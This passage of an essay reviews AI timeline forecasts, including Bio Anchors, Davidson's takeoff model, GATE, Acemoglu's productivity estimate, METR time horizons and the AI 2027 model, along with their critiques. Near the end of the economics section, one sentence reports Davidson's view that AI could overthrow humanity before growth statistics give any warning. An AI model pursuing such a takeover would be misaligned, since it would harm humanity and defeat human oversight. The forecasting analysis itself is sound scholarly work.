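Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six programs for classifying images, released between 2012 and 2019, until each did as well as AlexNet had in 2012. The 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required halved about every 16 months. Cotra also had a colleague's summary of an older study of six other areas, in which the halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months, but she did not examine that study in detail.

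She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. Researchers can work directly on doing well in an image test, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so any progress towards training one with less compute would be a by-product of other work. Such progress might also require advances on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra admits, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model, and she expected many readers to change the number, some of them in the opposite direction.

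Without the slowdown, a halving every 16 months moves the date in the example only from 2042 to about 2039. The choice of study was a bigger problem. Later research found that algorithmic progress appears about ten times slower on easy tasks than on hard ones, because researchers have already found most of the improvements for the easy ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. According to Alexander, efficiency for the most advanced AI grew by about 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed about 30%. He thinks this is the main reason her median now looks some twenty years too late.

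An adjusted parameter can look better founded than it is. The estimate of algorithmic progress drew on a careful study, so it looked much better founded than the estimate of the effective horizon length. But the study measured progress on a different kind of task, and this was not apparent from the data.

### Whether the anchors constrain the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had considered the computation needed to run a brain-like system but not the far larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky expects such mistakes because the computation that AI needs depends on methods nobody has found yet, and he sees no reason why it should match any quantity in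 biology. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, notes that Yudkowsky gave few numbers of his own, apart from a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

Kokotajlo's experience with the model gives this objection some support. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. One critic asked why, if the method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, its users don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that they still play a central role. The anchors did not make him and Cotra agree, but they did show where the two disagreed.

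Alexander thinks the doubts about the anchors don't matter much, because the highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimates. A published reply to Alexander rejects this defence. Its author imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a range of outcomes from the second coming of Christ to a visit from generous aliens. The extremes cancel out, but nobody would trust the 2.5% figure. The author adds that errors in a chain of guesses partly offset each other only when every guess is fairly close. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a total error of less than a factor of five, but a single guess with no connection to reality ruins the result.

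The comparison with the economist is a little unfair. Evolution did produce human intelligence, so the computation it used is a reasonable guess at an upper limit, even if the total includes many worms. But the reply is right that cancelling out proves nothing by itself. We would need an independent reason to trust the medium horizon, and Cotra relied mostly on her sense that it was about right.

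The commenter David Schneider-Joseph found a different weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. To judge how AI compares with the brain, Cotra looked at how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and at the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with AI algorithms, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But Cotra treated the answer as the computing requirement for 2020 algorithms and reduced it only for progress after 2020. If someone had done the same calculation in 2000, with the requirement halving every two years, the figure for 2020 would have been about 1,000 times lower.

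Cotra's comparison of AI systems with bees depends on the algorithms of 2020, so Schneider-Joseph's objection doesn't apply to all of her evidence. However, the comparison relies on an impression of whether a game-playing program is as sophisticated as a bee. The objection seems largely right, and it is surprising that more than five years passed before someone made it.

### Dependence on one or two inputs

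The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors, for all its elaborate detail, rested on one assumption, that computation will continue to get cheaper. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out a date from this one is still useful. He adds that transformative AI now seems likely to arrive before prices stop falling, so the assumption did not matter much. But nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress had little support. Alexander therefore calls him "spiritually correct", since the complicated-looking model did depend on one or two rough guesses, even if nostalgebraist emphasised the wrong one.

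Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research identified a related fault two years after the report. Cotra used a distribution for the required computation but single values for trends such as the fall in hardware prices, so the spread of her results left out much of the uncertainty about how fast the gap between available and required computation would close. Alexander points out that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Distributions for the trends would have widened the range, and a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more research.

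One of Alexander's readers suggested a less innocent explanation, that social pressure may have more or less settled the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubts this, because she had hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes to the model, none of which was simply to speed up algorithmic progress. The inputs were certainly flexible enough to give an earlier date, but that doesn't show that anyone used that flexibility to get a later one, and it is hard to think of evidence that would settle the matter.

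Yudkowsky and Alexander also disagree about the structure of the model. Yudkowsky expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this has not happened, because AI has improved mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms. He does credit Yudkowsky with a good argument for early dates, which is that either existing methods would succeed soon or people would find better ones well before the 2050s. The published reply gives Yudkowsky more credit than Alexander does. Its author estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting the model compute for longer before it answers. Another reader objected that this approach soon becomes more expensive than hiring people and had saved only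 about two years.

Whether this is a new method depends partly on how the term is defined, but Bio Anchors counts only the computation used in training, so it could not have predicted the improvement with any parameter values.

### Bounding a date

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms and still finds the model useful. He does not expect transformative AI to come from one enormous training run, or think that computation is the only major obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every important influence on temperature, Bio Anchors leaves out some factors that will almost certainly matter. But if its trends are roughly right, by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost any training run that seems necessary, and by 2100 they could match the computation of evolution. He concludes that it would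 be mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and more surprising if it had not arrived by 2100.

He turned this into probabilities of at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He would normally take mild surprise to mean 60% to 65%, but he lowered the 2060 figure to 50% because he thought such a striking claim carried a burden of proof. These are informal estimates, and the model is one of the things he considered.

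The defence works better for late dates than for early ones. If computation is the main obstacle and brute force becomes affordable by 2060, the model gives some reason to expect AI by then, because a cheaper method can only bring the date forward. It gives much less reason to rule out an early date, because it doesn't predict when somebody will find a cheaper method. Karnofsky nevertheless had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 above 50%. They may be wrong, but the estimated cost of brute force is not a good argument against them.

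## Economic models of automation and its effects

In Bio Anchors, AI has no effect on the world until somebody can afford the training run that produces transformative AI. But AI that can do only part of people's work already earns money, which pays for more chips, and it helps researchers improve algorithms and hardware. Some forecasters have added these effects using equations from growth economics. Their models forecast AI's effects on the economy as well as when transformative AI will arrive, but they need several inputs that Bio Anchors doesn't.

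### From a fifth of the work to all of it

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presented the Full Takeoff Model, an extension of Bio Anchors. The model estimates the length of takeoff, defined as the number of years between when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily perform all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably hand the tasks to AI within a year if they made this a priority. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

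The model works out how much effective compute goes into the largest training run each year:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software means algorithm quality, so doubling it makes each FLOP count for twice as much. Davidson's central guess is that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He took his distribution for this requirement from Bio Anchors and moved it up by a factor of ten, because doing all cognitive work is a harder target than being transformative. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP.

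This gap strongly affects how long takeoff lasts, but there is little evidence about its size. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, which Davidson, "extrapolating heroically", extends to 120 extra points for a brain ten times the size. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training computation, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. He settled on four orders of magnitude and considers anything from one to eight plausible.

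The rest of the model determines how quickly AI developers cross the gap. Spending rises fast once investors "wake up" to AI, which Davidson assumes will happen when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. As AI takes over more tasks, the economy grows faster and can afford bigger training runs, and research on software and hardware speeds up. In the central case, this help from AI shortens the crossing from about 12 years to about 5.

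Because of the feedback, a wider gap brings full automation forward for a given full-automation requirement, even though it makes takeoff longer. AI that can do a fifth of the work arrives earlier and starts helping sooner. The feedback also makes the date less sensitive to the requirement. Raising the requirement from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP, with a wider gap to match, delays full automation by 12 years, whereas the same change delays the date in Bio Anchors by 19 years.

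Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. He redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. Takeoff lasted a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors. When he lowered the median requirement to about 10^31 FLOP, the date moved to 2034 and the takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

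He then "eye-ball adjusted" the results to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in putting AI to use. His own 80% range for takeoff is 0.3 to 20 years, with almost the same median as the model's, so much of the width of his forecast comes from his judgement of what the model leaves out. He had also kept the Bio Anchors assumption that training algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, which Alexander later blamed for most of the error in Bio Anchors. Most measurements in particular fields gave a doubling time of one to two years, and a faster rate would have brought the date forward by 2 to 5 years.

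### When research speeds itself up

The equation for research in models of this kind is, in simplified form,

growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ / (software level)^β

λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to the software level, and the growth rate of software is proportional to (software level)^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves.

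Economists combine λ and β into the *returns to research*, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates without any extra chips or people if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Small differences in r around 1 have large effects. If λ is 1, r is 1.25 and the first doubling of software takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. The equation then gives infinitely many doublings in under eight years. If r is 0.8 instead, those three doublings take 14.3, 17.0 and 20.2 months. Some physical limit would stop the faster process, but software might improve enormously first.

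Davidson estimated returns of about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. He based the software figure partly on a "shaky" estimate of how fast research spending had grown. He concluded that self-accelerating software progress was more likely than not once AI could do all the research, and that superintelligence would probably follow within a year.

### How far the remaining tasks hold output back

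Until AI can do every task, its effect on output depends on how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this as the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity between automated and human tasks is 0.5, making the automated tasks 10% cheaper raises their relative use by only about 5%, so their share of spending falls. As automated tasks keep getting cheaper, human tasks take up a growing share of spending and increasingly limit output. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. For example, a hospital that gets all its paperwork done for free still needs nurses. If the elasticity is above 1, enough AI can make up for any shortage of people.

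Suppose AI automates a share x of all tasks and the workers move to the tasks that remain. Each of those tasks then gets 1/(1 − x) times as many workers, and output rises by at least that factor as long as AI keeps up on its own tasks. If AI labour is unlimited, output rises further, up to a ceiling that Davidson also gives. Written in terms of the elasticity σ, for values below 1, the ceiling is

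(1 / (1 − x))^(1 / (1 − σ))

In an invented example, AI automates half of all tasks over 20 years.

| Elasticity | Output multiplied by, at most | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7.2% |
| 0.67 (Davidson's guess) | 8 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 32 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 41% |

Participants in this debate often call growth above 30% a year explosive. Depending on the elasticity, the same automation therefore either adds about as much growth as the world economy already has or makes growth explosive. The result in the bottom row requires an implausible amount of AI. If AI supplies 1,000 times as much work on each automated task as people used to, output in that row rises about 26-fold instead of 1,024-fold, while at an elasticity of 0.5 output still rises almost exactly 4-fold. Output is limited by people when the elasticity is low and by the supply of chips when it is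 high.

### GATE

Epoch AI developed these ideas into *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy that the group calls an integrated assessment model. The term comes from climate economics, where Robert Pindyck has criticised such models for relying on guessed inputs.

GATE has three modules. In the first, investment in chips and research raises effective compute. The second uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third combines people, digital workers and capital to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner who knows how AI will develop makes all the investment decisions to maximize the benefit people get from consumption over time.

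World output and the size of the labour force are measured, but the inputs that determine when automation happens are mostly judgements. In the model, full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP, a central value from Bio Anchors. Automation accelerates from about 10^30.5 FLOP, though by the paper's own account the evidence for this lower threshold is weak. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, between two published economy-wide estimates of 0.45 and 0.87.

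With these defaults, the model projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, consider this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). They were surprised by how little automation is needed to produce such growth. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI has automated roughly 50% to 70% of them.

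Part of the explanation is that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, which was enormous for its time, involved commitments of $500 billion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner is willing to spend heavily to automate their work a little sooner. Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons why real investors spend so much less, such as expected regulation and the difficulty of capturing the benefits of research, but they can't say which matters most.

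Epoch AI added three optional settings to its model that slow growth. One reduces the returns that investors see from research, another makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and the third prevents workers from moving to new tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho left the settings off by default, partly because modellers who keep adding bottlenecks to slow a model's growth may end up forcing it to give the answer they want. This is a fair worry, but users must then choose between a default that its makers don't believe and a slower version that depends on somebody's judgement about how strong the settings should be.

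The GATE team concludes that confident scepticism about explosive growth is hard to justify, since growth accelerates under a wide range of inputs. However, this result depends heavily on two structural assumptions that changing the inputs does not test. The model assumes that AI can eventually do any task given enough computation, and that digital workers can replace people even at physical jobs without needing robots. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, also notes that the model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, an omission that tends to lower its growth estimates. The team recommends treating the results as a qualitative description and not as precise predictions.

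### Evidence on substitution

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between tasks that AI does and tasks that people do across an economy. Modellers mostly borrow and adjust estimates of how easily capital substitutes for labour. Even if those estimates apply to AI, their range is too wide to be of much help. In the example above, an elasticity of 0.45 limits the rise in output to 3.5-fold, while one of 0.87 allows a rise of about 200-fold.

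AI research requires computing power for experiments, so millions of AI systems doing research may achieve little if computing power is scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing power are good substitutes.

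Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models. On that assumption, each experiment needed more compute over time because the models grew so quickly, and the same data give an elasticity of about zero. If this is right, software progress can't keep accelerating without more chips unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

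The data include only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computation in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. More data would help, but the two results differ because of a structural assumption about what an experiment is. Choosing between them requires knowing how well small experiments predict results in large models.

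### Evidence on returns to research

Most other studies of the returns to software research give a central estimate close to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his estimate with those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Erdil and colleagues (2024).

| Study | Kind of software | Central estimate | Range |
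|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range is entirely above 1. Computer vision and chess are also imperfect guides to future research at AI companies, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than these ranges.

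Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI on a fixed set of tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. He calculates the returns to research by dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second, which gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The 0.92 is an average of four estimates. Three concern the cost of training a model, but he needs the cost of running one, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. The fourth concerns running costs but relies on a few freely available models and one science test. Used alone, it would raise the returns to 1.36. Although both growth rates come from data, whether progress accelerates slightly or substantially depends on a judgement about which data to trust.

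His second condition is that AI must take over the research tasks people still do quickly enough. Otherwise, running more AI researchers on the same chips achieves little. He measures the speed of this takeover by the growth in AI's time horizons and borrows GATE's elasticity for research tasks. AI seems to meet the condition, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation, both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure next. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the elasticity would remove only 2%. The elasticity matters less here than in the earlier example because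 there it determined how much output grows, whereas Tadepalli asks only whether progress accelerates, and his second condition is met by a wide margin at most elasticities. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it doesn't address the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a far smaller effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates how much it will raise American productivity over ten years by multiplying three numbers:

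19.9% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The first is the share of work, by value, in tasks AI could affect. The second is the share of those tasks that will be profitable for companies to automate within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. The last is the average cost saving per task. He calculates it from the 27% labour saving found in experiments with early chatbots, adjusted because labour is only a little over half of costs. He then lowers the overall result to about 0.53%, because the tasks in those experiments were easier than many that AI would have to do later. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger because it includes extra investment, but according to Potlogea and Ho it is still under 2%.

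Each number in this decomposed estimate comes from a published study, but the estimate still depends heavily on judgement. Acemoglu took the 23% from research on computer vision and applied it to AI in general. He also used savings from early chatbots for the whole decade, which assumes that later systems won't save much more on each task. He left out the possibility that AI speeds up science because he thought large gains from that were unlikely within ten years.

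To see which inputs make his results differ from GATE's, we can change them one at a time. The table gives the total rise in output or productivity for two shares of automated tasks. The second row uses GATE's default elasticity and gives the maximum rise when AI labour is unlimited and the capital stock stays fixed.

| | 4.6% of tasks | 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves 14.4% on each task | 0.66% | 4.3% |
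| AI labour is unlimited | 8% | 80% |

Acemoglu's estimate is at the top left. Raising the share of tasks to 30% multiplies the gain by more than six. Making AI labour unlimited multiplies the gain by about twelve at the smaller share and almost nineteen at the larger one. Both inputs are judgements about what AI will be able to do, so an economist could accept GATE's production equation and still expect a small effect. Even the 80% rise, spread over ten years, is growth of about 6% a year. GATE's default gives far higher growth because the planner's huge investments make automation happen sooner.

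### What growth in 2026 can decide

GATE's defaults already look wrong as a forecast. Investors spent far less than $25 trillion on AI in 2025, and world growth in 2026 is far below 23%. These misses are evidence against the assumption of an all-knowing planner and perhaps against the automation schedule. They provide little evidence about the elasticity, because we can only learn how much human tasks limit output by observing an economy in which AI has automated many other tasks.

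Acemoglu's estimate is hard to test because the predicted effect is small. A productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, and the business cycle often moves productivity growth by far more. One or two years of ordinary growth would fit his estimate, but also one several times larger. If AI added half a percentage point a year, the total gain would exceed his ten-year figure in about 16 months. Economists would still have to show that AI was responsible, and to separate the use of AI from the building of data centres, which adds to GDP before AI has automated anything.

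Slow growth has at least three possible explanations: AI may be able to do few tasks, companies may be slow to use it, or the remaining human tasks may be a severe bottleneck. To tell these apart, economists would need to measure how much work AI does as well as growth. Growth of 3% would be strong evidence against GATE's account of production if AI were doing 30% of all tasks, but it would be unsurprising if AI were doing only 3% of them.

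The Full Takeoff Model is even harder to test with these data, because it forecasts what AI could readily do, and companies may take years to use those abilities. Davidson thinks AI could become powerful enough to overthrow humanity soon after it actually adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy, or even before. If so, growth statistics might look fairly normal until it was too late for them to be a useful warning.

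## Models that extrapolate measured AI performance

AI's abilities show up in growth statistics only after companies put it to use, but researchers can test a new AI system within weeks of its release. If the results follow a steady trend, a forecaster can extend the trend to the level that some milestone seems to require. The forecaster has to guess how well a system that reaches the milestone would do on the test, but not how much computation it would take to train one, which is the main guess in Bio Anchors.

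### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these forecasts rely on METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group arrives at the number. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its hundred or more self-contained tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

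chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If k is 1, the chance is 80% when t is a quarter of h, so a system with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

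The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since grown faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

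To get a date from the trend, a forecaster needs one more number, the horizon that the milestone requires:

months to wait = doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the current horizon is 40 hours and the milestone requires a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must double 5.6 times, which would take 20 months at the recent pace, until mid-2028. The date would be mid-2027 if the milestone required only a working month, and mid-2030 if it required a hundred working years. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach a working year in early 2030.

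### Noise and unrealistic tasks

The current horizon is a measured parameter, but METR cannot measure it precisely for the best systems. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twelve times the lower bound, and at recent rates the horizon takes over a year to grow that much. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the test, which left METR few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR warned that its tasks at the time could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

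Most of the human times for the longest tasks are also estimates. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than 8 hours (METR, 2026). In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wrote that the people who did the long tasks seemed to be more skilled than those who did the short ones, and that the way METR fits its curve can give a system a shorter horizon when it improves on some tasks.

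Many critics worry more about the kind of task. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, can be scored by a computer, and don't require working with colleagues. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion seems too strong, since METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work. But the horizons in those fields start from very different levels, so a forecaster who uses the software figures for research as a whole may get the date wrong by years.

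The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included longer and more open-ended tasks. AI systems still did worse on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

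AI companies have begun to publish figures on how AI performs in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. That horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but in October it was about 18 times shorter than GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is crude because it uses just two figures for each month, but it suggests that agents became much more likely to complete hard tasks and only slightly more reliable on easy ones.

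It also helps to explain why Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws such a pessimistic conclusion from the same source. He uses the 80% horizon, which he puts at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend imply horizons 33 to 41 times as long. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecasts by about a year and a half, but Naam argues that it is growing. His figures matter most for work that nobody checks. Where people or other AI systems can easily check a result and try again, the 50% horizon is probably the better guide.

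### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in the near future. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a timelines model to go with it. The model forecast when a *superhuman coder* would be developed. The AI Futures Project defines this as an AI that gets as much done as a company would if its programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.

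The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that the next doubling would take 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought ten years. Each gave about a 40% probability to steady doubling and about 40% to *superexponential* growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then moved its forecast earlier because it assumed AI would help with the research.

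Under superexponential growth, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. If the first one takes T months, the first n together take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches T / 0.1, or ten times the length of the first doubling. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even without counting AI's help with research. Roodman's curve for world output reaches infinity in the same way.

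The date when the curve reaches infinity depends on the length of the first doubling and on the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last, but not on what AI can do at the start. Going from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about a month and a half of work, takes ten doublings, which last 29 months on this curve. If AI in 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need 36 more doublings to reach 256 hours. Those would add 13 years if each took 4.5 months, but they add only 15 months on the superexponential curve.

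### A critique of the model and the reply

A computational physicist raised this objection in a critique published in June 2025, after reading the model's code. Someone else had already run the 15-nanosecond experiment on the full model. The model's most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the model also included slower types of growth.

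The critic was especially surprised that every run used the same starting horizon of 15 minutes and the same 10%, when the model drew most of its inputs from distributions. The 10% is one of the most influential numbers in the model. The horizon takes 90 months to become infinite with 5%, and 30 months with 15%. A graph that the group had shared widely had 15% in its caption, but it turned out not to come from the model.

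The data could not determine the shape of the curve either. The critic fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had compared a steady exponential with a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted much better.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, which began by forecasting when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But their simulations used dates they had entered themselves, from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. The critic also applied the model's formula for research speed to past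 years. It implied that AI had sped up progress by well over half since 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and the group paid the critic a $500 bounty. They accepted that the graph did not represent the model and withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also agreed that they should have made it clearer that the RE-Bench dates had been adjusted by judgement and that even the "exponential" version speeds up once AI helps with research. By then, Lifland had an updated model that treated the 10% as uncertain. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, and it gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

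The forecasters argued that a model should not leave out an important influence just because nobody has data on it. Lifland expected superexponential growth mainly because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed much easier to him than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. The critic replied that this may be true of people, who can spend years learning as they work. On the model's curve, however, the horizon would rise from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. That is hardly enough time to train a new AI system, and the critic could not see what else would cause the improvement.

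Lifland and Kokotajlo seem right that steady doubling is also an assumption, and that its simplicity does not make it likely. But their argument only supports some acceleration, probably at horizons far longer than those of 2025. It doesn't support a constant 10% that starts immediately, and much of the model's probability for 2027 depended on that. Lifland, speaking only for himself, later agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecasts.

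### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The new model's dates for the superhuman coder were about three to five years later, mainly because AI in it gave less help with research along the way.

The model begins with the automation of coding. It extends METR's trend but treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute rather than of calendar time. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if companies run short of chips or money, and faster if AI speeds up research. This stage ends when the horizon reaches the level the forecaster has chosen for the Automated Coder.

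AI then has to acquire *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but it still needs computing power to run them, so faster coding helps less and less. AI with better taste learns more from each experiment. This stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher and makes all other human researchers unnecessary.

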